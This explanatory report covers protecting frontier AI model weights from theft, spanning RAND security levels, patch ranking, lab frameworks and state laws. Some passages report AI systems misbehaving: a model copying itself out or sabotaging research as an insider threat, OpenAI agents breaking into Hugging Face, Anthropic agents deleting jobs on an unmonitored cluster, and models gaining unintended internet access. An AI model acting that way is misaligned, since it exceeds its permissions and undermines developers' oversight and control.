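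RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, and the layers failed independently, the chance of getting through all of them would be 25% with two layers, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. Real layers often share a supplier, an administrator or a login system, so one failure may open several at once.

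### What to start first

RAND also said which measures were urgent in 2024 and which would take longer:

| RAND's view in 2024 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Urgent, and mostly feasible within about a year | Plan for theft by a full range of attackers; bring all copies of the weights into a few monitored systems; cut the number of people with access; make interfaces resistant to copying; set up insider-threat programmes; build several layers of defence; hire skilled outsiders to imitate real attackers |
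| Urgent but harder | Use confidential computing |
| Worth starting soon because it may take years, perhaps five | Physically limit the flow of data from systems that hold weights; set up isolated networks for training and research; develop hardware that lets people run a model but protects its weights |

Most of the urgent measures belong to SL3, and frontier labs had not yet fully implemented them. RAND generally advises a lab to complete one level before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply with each level. A lab that needs to move up several levels within a few years should start the slow measures at the same time as the easier ones.

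In 2024, some of these measures existed only as ideas or early products. Confidential computing wasn't ready for production use, and the special hardware for running models still needed development. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

Confidential computing has advanced since then. The AI lab Anthropic and the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, have published design principles for running a model while protecting its weights, its users' data, or both. But *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still identifies gaps in the chips. For example, memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a separate main processor, and commercial designs don't account for physical attacks. Chipmakers take years to develop new security features,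 so a lab that wants them has to ask early.

RAND has also become more optimistic. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that SL5 data centres for running finished models "can be implemented today using proven technologies". They would have devices that let data travel in only one direction, limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also calls for work to begin on detailed design and prototypes, so its conclusion rests on the necessary parts existing rather than on tests of a finished building.

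### No order within a level

Once a lab has decided which attackers matter, it can use the levels to choose which group of measures to complete first. The levels don't rank the measures within a group or estimate how much risk each one removes for its cost. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belonged at a level than about which ones mattered most.

A fixed value for each measure would be hard to calculate, because its benefit depends on what else the lab has built. Suppose an attacker can try five independent routes to the weights, each with a 20% chance of success:

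| Routes the lab has closed | Chance that at least one open route works | Reduction from closing the latest route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | – |
| 1 | 59% | 8 points |
| 2 | 49% | 10 points |
| 3 | 36% | 13 points |
| 4 | 20% | 16 points |
| 5 | 0% | 20 points |

All five routes are equally dangerous, but closing the last one removes more than twice as much risk as closing the first. This helps explain why RAND wants labs to complete a level, and why it warns that extra spending on defending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in the defence against another. For example, an attacker who finds one forgotten copy of the weights can bypass the protections on the other copies.

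The clearest public guidance is to begin with whatever takes longest. If a lab wants to reach SL4 by the end of 2028, it must begin a two-year building project by the end of 2026. It could delay a three-month project to cut staff access until late September 2028 and still meet the deadline, but then too many people would have access to the weights for almost two more years. Lead times determine when a lab must begin each job, but they don't show which job would reduce the risk most in the meantime.

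### Untested levels and tested forecasts

The levels rest on expert judgement, and nobody has the data to check whether labs at SL3 lose their weights less often than labs at SL2. That comparison would need many labs, reliable information about their defences and a record of thefts, but there are only a few frontier labs and no confirmed thefts.

RAND's experts also agreed less about the higher security levels. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about details of SL3. On the highest levels, some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The advice is therefore least reliable for labs worried about governments, which also need the most expensive measures.

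EPSS has much better evidence behind it, though for a narrower question. Researchers have repeatedly checked its forecasts against recorded attacks, but a lab can't use those tests to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on isolating a network or checking its suppliers.

Labs can test some protective measures by staging attacks. SL3 includes attacks by an elite outside team with access to the lab's designs and code, and SL4 requires a lab to try to steal its own weights, by hand and with automated tools. If an attack succeeds, the lab learns where its defences fail, which could help it decide what to build next. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a state might have methods that the testers lack.

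### Levels for research ideas

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's approach to "algorithmic insights", the research ideas that make models better or cheaper to train. They list 44 attack routes, 38 from the 2024 study and six new ones. Each of their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, adds measures to the corresponding level for weights, so ISL3 includes everything in SL3. A lab could still choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its ideas if it thought thieves were more likely to target the weights.

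The main protection for ideas is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive work to colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal lists of who may know what, and ISL4 uses encryption to separate the groups' data. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups, staff face travel restrictions, and the lab provides living quarters on site.

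Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". They estimate what a lab would probably need to protect a given idea from a given class of attacker, and leave the lab to decide which ideas are worth protecting.

Their evidence is also expert opinion, from a smaller group than in 2024. Twenty people took part in the workshop study, half of them remotely in their own time, and only one had expertise in AI research. The researchers also interviewed eight experts. They used participants' ratings to calculate "gap scores", which compare attackers' abilities with the effectiveness of defences. Such scores could help a lab order the measures within a level.

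The new framework gives labs little reason to delay protecting their weights, because the measures that protect ideas build on those that protect weights. At the higher levels, protecting ideas disrupts daily work more than protecting weights does, because a lab can restrict access to a file, but its researchers still need to discuss their ideas with each other.

### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025, is trying to work out what SL5 would require in practice. Its members include security staff from AI labs, data centre operators and government specialists. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier labs doesn't reach SL5. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

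The standard by Thiergart and colleagues, the group's first draft from March 2026, covers only requirements that need years of preparation, such as secure buildings, suitable chips and staff vetting. It is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, so that organisations already using the catalogue can see what SL5 adds.

The design has two zones. The outer zone is the whole network for developing and training models, which has no connection to outside networks. Inside it are smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building, that hold the protected weights. Only tested and digitally signed code can run in an enclave, and there is a physical limit on how much data can leave. Researchers and AI agents try out new code in the outer zone, under looser rules. The strictest measures therefore apply to the machines where a theft would do the most harm.

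Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and they don't know whether anyone can reliably detect harmful material hidden in training data. They also question whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a state. If they can't, labs would have to move large files between sites on physical drives, which might make it impractical to train one model in several places.

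They also treat an AI model that acts against its developer's wishes as a kind of insider, since it might sabotage research or copy itself outside the lab. This threat is no longer hypothetical, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Many defences against state attackers would also help here, but the first draft contains no measures designed specifically for this threat.

### Checklists

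One objection to security levels is that labs may treat them as checklists. RAND says its lists should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them, and that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Even so, the levels are becoming more formal. The agenda for a July workshop held by NIST (2026) included talks on an SL5 "overlay" and a "RAND SL3 Standard". NIST has also published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson that analyses threats to AI data centres and suggests solutions.

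A lab can complete a checklist and still be insecure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns monitoring methods that work in ordinary company networks may be infeasible at the data rates of an AI data centre. A lab might install a monitoring product, count the requirement as met, and miss a theft because the product can't inspect enough of the traffic.

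RAND argues that without security levels, companies can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires. That matters more when a theft would also harm the public. This is a good argument for a common scale, especially for SL1 and SL2, where experts largely agree on the measures. At SL4 and SL5, a completed list of measures is weaker evidence of security, and attempts to break in are a better guide to whether the measures work.

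### The cost to research

Strict security can also slow research. In a 2025 conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart said that compartmentalisation as strict as in most US government insider programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Government security clearances also take too long for the industry, and many of its technical staff aren't US citizens. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought a lab couldn't protect its weights without cutting that number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

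Restricted interfaces let researchers run experiments without reading the weight file, so the lab can withdraw direct access without stopping the research. The two zones in the SL5 draft have a similar purpose. But researchers couldn't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, and at least two authorised people would have to be present whenever anyone was in the protected areas.

When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about these costs, the experts generally didn't dispute that strong security was expensive or that states were a threat. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption, which depends on the value of what the lab is protecting. A lab might reasonably accept SL5 restrictions for a model that can automate AI research, but not for one that rivals are about to match.

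### Can a lab protect a model in use from a state?

The most serious doubt about SL5 concerns models that people are using. A lab can lock stored weights away, but a working model has to receive questions and send answers, and every connection gives an attacker something to try. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open problem whether a lab at SL5 could run its models at all. The answer seems to depend on who uses the model:

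| Use | Prospects for SL5 |
|---|---|
| Training, research and internal use on an isolated network | The SL5 Task Force aims to make this possible by 2028 or 2029 |
| Running a finished model with limited connections and fixed software | RAND said in August 2026 that proven technology is sufficient |
| Serving a model over the internet | RAND said in 2024 that no lab could yet protect such a model from the most capable attackers |

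RAND's 2026 conclusion is compatible with its 2024 one because the data centres it proposes would have limited connections. A lab that sells its best model to the public still has the most difficulty protecting it. The lab could keep its most dangerous models for internal use, but it would lose the income from selling them.

Suppliers are another obstacle to SL5, which requires hardware from extremely reliable sources. AI data centres depend on some components made in China, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. A lab can't replace a whole supply chain quickly or by itself. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to improve hardware, software, staff vetting and buildings, so that the US government and American companies would have the option of SL5 if they later decide they need it.

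Trying to reach SL5 could be worthwhile even if a lab falls short, because the levels are cumulative and the lab first builds the defences against criminals and ordinary state operations. It is also likely to face far more of those ordinary operations than top-priority ones. Thiergart argues that labs can make attacks far more expensive even if they can't stop them all.

Proving that a lab had reached SL5 would be very hard. RAND's definition requires only that someone "could plausibly" claim the system would stop most top-priority operations. No ordinary security test has resources close to those of an OC5 operation. A test could show that a lab had fallen short of SL5, but passing one would be little evidence that the lab could withstand a state determined to get its weights.

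## What AI labs and the law say about priorities

A lab that has chosen a security level still has to decide which fixes to make first. The most direct public advice from a frontier lab is Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), a guide for other organisations published on 10 April. Members of Anthropic's security and research teams wrote it, drawing partly on their own practice, and ordered the advice by which defences they had seen hold up and which they had seen weaken. Labs publish much less about how they set priorities for protecting their own weights, and the law leaves most of the choice to them.

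### Anthropic's advice on patching

Anthropic recommends the following order:

- Patch everything on KEV immediately, and treat any listed flaw that attackers can reach over a network as an emergency.
- Choose an EPSS threshold, and patch everything above it next.
- Patch internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, and fix other flaws within days.
- Automate patches and restarts wherever the risk of an outage is acceptable, because waiting for someone to approve them adds delay.

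The first two steps are consistent with Shimizu and Hashimoto's test, in which EPSS identified a few exploited flaws that weren't on KEV. But Anthropic doesn't recommend a particular EPSS threshold, and the choice makes a large difference. Gordeychik's study showed that a lower threshold gives early warning of more urgent flaws but also many more false alarms.

The 24-hour deadline is much stricter than the 21 days RAND allowed for production systems at SL2, and stricter than the three days CISA gives US agencies for their most urgent flaws. The 24 hours start when an exploit becomes available, so a team has to know that one exists. If an attacker uses AI to turn a patch into an exploit and keeps it private, the deadline may pass before any defender knows about the exploit. The advice to fix other flaws within days reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

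Empirical Security agrees with the order but argues that most teams get stuck on the next step, working out which flaws matter on their own network. It sells a product for this step, called Local Models. It warns that faster repairs without that knowledge mostly produce "churn, breakage, and wasted effort". Anthropic's guide briefly addresses this step. It suggests tools that check whether a program ever runs the vulnerable code, and AI models that use a company's records of its machines to estimate how exposed each flaw is. It gives no test results for them.

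Flaws in a company's own code have no CVE and so no EPSS score. Anthropic recommends ranking them by exposure. A team should start with code that handles untrusted input, controls who may do what, or is reachable from the internet. It should also look early at old code whose developers have left, because that code has usually had the least recent review.

### Barriers for an intruder who gets in

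The guide's other main theme is what happens after an attacker gets in. Anthropic distinguishes defences that merely make an attack tedious from those that hold "even when the attacker has unlimited patience". The first kind includes extra machines to pass through, rate limits, unusual port numbers and login codes sent by text message, all of which an AI agent can work through without getting bored. The second kind includes credentials tied to a physical device, short-lived access tokens and the absence of a network path.

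Patching makes it harder to get in, and barriers limit what an intruder can reach afterwards. An invented example shows how the two combine. Suppose that an attacker has a 30% chance of getting in through a known flaw, and then a 10% chance of getting from there to the weights:

| Situation | Chance of getting in | Chance of then reaching the weights | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 10% | 3% |
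| Better patching | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Fewer network paths | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Both | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Better patching, but the attacker has a zero-day that always works | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Both, but the attacker has such a zero-day | 100% | 2% | 2% |

The size of each improvement is made up, but the last two rows show that, in general, better patching doesn't help against an attacker who enters through a zero-day, whereas removing a network path still does. But barriers take longer to build, and the firewalls and login systems that enforce them also need prompt patching.

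The distinction is less clear for limits on outgoing data. Anthropic counts rate limits among the weaker defences, yet a bandwidth limit is the first control it lists for its own weights, and RAND also recommends one. A patient thief can still copy the weights slowly under any such limit, so it helps only if someone is watching and can cut the connection before the copying finishes.

### Which thieves Anthropic tries to stop

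Anthropic protects its most capable models with a set of measures called ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic says that these measures are meant to protect the weights from most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, and from unsophisticated insiders. It excludes three groups:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with novel attacks or by compromising an employee
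- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build novel attacks using zero-days
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with lasting access to systems that process the weights

A footnote defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. This definition doesn't require skill, so the third exclusion is wider than the word "sophisticated" suggests. It covers the employees a thief would most want to bribe.

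ASL-3 differs from RAND's similarly named SL3, which is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates. The difference grew on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic revised its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Until then, according to Anthropic's record of changes, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic also published a report on implementing ASL-3 that month.

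The February report names ten controls. Five of them closely match the barriers that Anthropic recommends to others:

| Advice in the April guide | Controls around Anthropic's own weights |
|---|---|
| Credentials tied to a device | Staff log in with hardware security keys, and only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights |
| Access that soon expires | Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour |
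| Missing network paths | Anthropic separates more sensitive systems from less sensitive ones, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations |

The other five are bandwidth limits, approval by a second employee, a ban on unapproved software on staff devices, restrictions on where anyone can store weights in the cloud, and central monitoring. This list is more specific than a promise of "strong security", but it doesn't state how fast data can leave under the bandwidth limit, how many people can approve access, or which systems are exempt.

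Anthropic published a second Risk Report in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, finds its scope essentially unchanged. Anthropic still excludes sophisticated insiders and states with novel chains of zero-days, and says that no frontier developer can currently stop them. The August report lists ten controls, but Anthropic has redacted caveats about six of them without identifying which six. In February it marked a redaction for only one control, approval by a second employee. The controls may be no weaker than before, since Anthropic may have described their limits more fully in the private version.

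According to the same commentary, Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect, for three reasons. It is adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies. AI models are improving faster than defences. And as Anthropic blocks other ways to obtain a model's abilities, such as distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

The August report also describes a breach that began with a flaw at a supplier. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had reached the weights. A ranking that covered only flaws on Anthropic's own machines might easily have left this one out.

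### What Anthropic plans to build first

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its main safety document, has since February separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. The two columns differ most for the most capable models:

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation for the industry |
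|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3 | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research projects and close monitoring of its own AI development | Roughly RAND's SL4 |

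SL4 is meant to stop the standard operations of leading states. ASL-3 excludes those operations from its scope when they target Anthropic. The company says it can't commit to the right-hand column by itself. Explaining the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) argued that a company would probably find it difficult or impossible to withstand state attackers alone. It also argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace.

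This argument has some merit, because a state that can steal an equally capable model from a rival gains less from stealing Anthropic's. But it is weaker when one lab is ahead, because that lab's weights are then the ones worth stealing. Anthropic partly accepts this. It promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks.

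Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a rare example of a lab showing how it chooses between protective measures. In February 2026 it listed several candidates for long-term security research, including a small-scale version of a highly secure research environment, a study of confidential computing and a pilot scheme for vetting staff. *Previous goals*, an archive of the roadmap, shows that Anthropic had chosen two projects by April. One was the secure research environment, with isolated networks. The other was a way to check that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which would help detect tampering but not theft.

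In May, Anthropic moved resources from the secure environment to a goal it calls "Leveling up across the board", a long list of smaller improvements. It postponed the first phase of the prototype from 15 May to 30 September because it thought the smaller improvements would do more for safety. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. RAND had advised labs to start work on isolated networks early, so the delay of four and a half months is a drawback.

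By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure how much productivity was lost. It had done little on the physical security that such a network would need. It now plans to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". It also added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform, as it builds more data centres of its own.

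Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of the long list by 1 July 2027, but its public roadmap doesn't give the list's details. It thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", which could be several months before that deadline. It expects to have met most of its goals by then. Anthropic describes security as a matter of the weakest link, and by that reasoning the items it leaves out could matter more than those it completes.

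### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's reports start from the attacker, while the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie security mainly to what a model can do:

| Lab | What calls for stronger security | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches a "High" or "Critical" capability threshold | OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "critical capability level", each with its own recommended security level | Version 3.1, in April 2026, added a stricter version of Security Level 2 and a new tier of capability levels to track |

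This approach shows when a lab intends to raise its defences. It doesn't by itself show which thieves those defences can stop.

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company won't release a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches a Critical threshold, it must do so during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of version 2, says that High capability in biology or chemistry triggers security controls, but that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capability.

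That gap became important in 2026. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was already dealing with its own agents' July intrusion at Hugging Face. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI immediately tightened network access, permissions and the isolation of test environments across its research systems. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. OpenAI chose these measures to contain its own models, but the tighter permissions and network access should also hinder a thief.

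OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). Its section on security risk management is about two pages long, which leaves room for general commitments but not for much detail about how the company ranks its fixes.

Google DeepMind first attached security levels to dangerous capabilities in February 2025, to show "where the strongest efforts to curb exfiltration risk are needed" (Google DeepMind, 2025). The levels roughly followed RAND's scale. ConductAtlas, which summarises company policies, reports that DeepMind's framework treats weight protection as essential because a thief could remove most of a model's safeguards. The framework recommends particularly high security for models that can do AI research. DeepMind says it also applies some security measures during normal development, before a model reaches a critical level.

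The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was published on 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, considers the new "Security Level 2+" an improvement. The level's name suggests a standard between SL2 and SL3, which would still be well below what RAND recommends for defending against states. The analysis also criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

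### Outside estimates

The best-known outside estimate of the labs' security comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force. In May 2025, she thought that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that perhaps a few very advanced ones had begun some SL4 work, and that some labs were at "a much lower security point". This was her own assessment, and she noted that the labs don't publish their levels. Her work with security staff from several labs makes the estimate somewhat more credible, but she didn't say which labs were at each level or describe a method that others could repeat.

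The estimate is also 18 months old. Labs have added defences since then, but AI models have become much better at breaking into networks, so a lab could have improved its defences a good deal without becoming safer from the same attackers. Thiergart's view roughly agrees with RAND's in 2024 that frontier labs still had urgent SL3 measures to finish. It also fits Anthropic's statement in August 2026 that no frontier developer can stop the most capable states. All three sources suggest that labs could stop many criminals but not a determined government, though they don't support ranking the labs against each other.

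Insiders are one reason for caution about labs that seem close to SL3. Thiergart gave the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip designs, although many people regard Google as a leader in security. Weights are harder to carry away than documents.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules bear most directly on the security of frontier models:

| Rules | Status | Main duties that bear on weights |
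|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers weight security; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Independent annual audits of large developers from 2028, alongside duties similar to California's |
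| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act | Decide which attackers to defend against and take suitable measures; report serious breaches, including theft of weights, within five days |

SB 53 applies in full to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish frameworks that describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. A developer that publishes a weak plan and follows it could therefore comply, although the public could at least see that the plan was weak.

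SB 53 requires companies to report theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a spy copied a model and quietly ran it abroad, the company might never have to report it. The EU code has no such condition for thefts of weights, but companies report to regulators, not to the public.

New York based its law on California's. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for large developers, which face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in July that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of such companies. The first audits are more than a year away, but they could be more useful than published frameworks for judging security, because a company can show auditors things that it wouldn't publish.

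The EU code contains the most detail about security. Companies that sign it agree to define a security goal that covers outside attackers and insiders and takes account of what their models can do. Its measures include a register of all copies of the weights, restricted interfaces, and regular software updates and patch management. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example company framework drawn mainly from the code. The example provides sample wording but leaves some sections blank because each company has to supply its own measures.

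None of the four appears to prescribe any method for ranking fixes, such as CVSS, EPSS or KEV. Even the EU code, which mentions patching, sets no order or deadline. CISA's directive sets an order and deadlines, but only for US agencies and, through FedRAMP, their cloud suppliers.

The laws may become stricter. In its June 2026 proposals for federal legislation, Anthropic (2026) recommended that developers publish a risk report at least every six months and that theft of weights count as a critical safety incident. It also wanted states to keep full authority to set their own rules unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Outsiders would learn more about risks from more reports, but not necessarily how a lab ranks its security fixes.

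### What the labs keep secret

No frontier lab appears to have published its list of open flaws, its EPSS threshold or the time it takes to install patches. The closest Anthropic has come is a set of plans from October 2024 to update staff devices automatically and restrict the access of any device that fell behind on critical updates. Anthropic gave no deadline and didn't define "critical". The April guide is more specific, but Anthropic wrote it for others and doesn't report whether it meets the 24-hour deadline itself.

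Outsiders therefore can't calculate the coverage or efficiency of a lab's ranking. They can't tell whether a lab fixes a flaw with a low EPSS score sooner when it is on a machine that leads to the weights, or compare one lab's patching with another's. A published control can also have exceptions that outsiders don't know about. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an example from inside the company. AI agents were working without monitoring on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

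Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, similarly questions whether the company would notice a problem. He points out that an evaluation gave Anthropic's models unintended internet access 141,006 times, which the company discovered only in a later review. These cases involve AI models, not thieves, but they show why a list of controls is limited evidence that the controls work.

Labs have good reasons for some of the secrecy. Attackers could use a list of unpatched flaws to decide where to start, and a list of exempt machines would be almost as useful. They could infer from a lab's EPSS threshold which flaws it was likely to leave open, and even from an average patch time roughly how long a new exploit would keep working. Anthropic says it redacts its roadmap partly to avoid giving attackers too much information about its current protections. In the August report, it withheld details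 of weaknesses in its monitoring so that they wouldn't end up in search engines or AI training data.

These reasons are stronger for some facts than for others. Revealing a lab's unfixed flaws is dangerous, but revealing the share of KEV flaws it fixed on time last year would help an attacker much less. Labs also have other reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting trade secrets and avoiding embarrassment, and a reader of a redacted page often can't tell which reason applied. SB 53 allows redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Companies must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

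A lab can also let outsiders inspect its defences without publishing the details. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires an outside review of a Risk Report if it is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research. The reviewers would see almost everything and publish their opinion of the redactions. For other reports, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, can request a review. According to Mowshowitz, the trust had not requested one for the August report.
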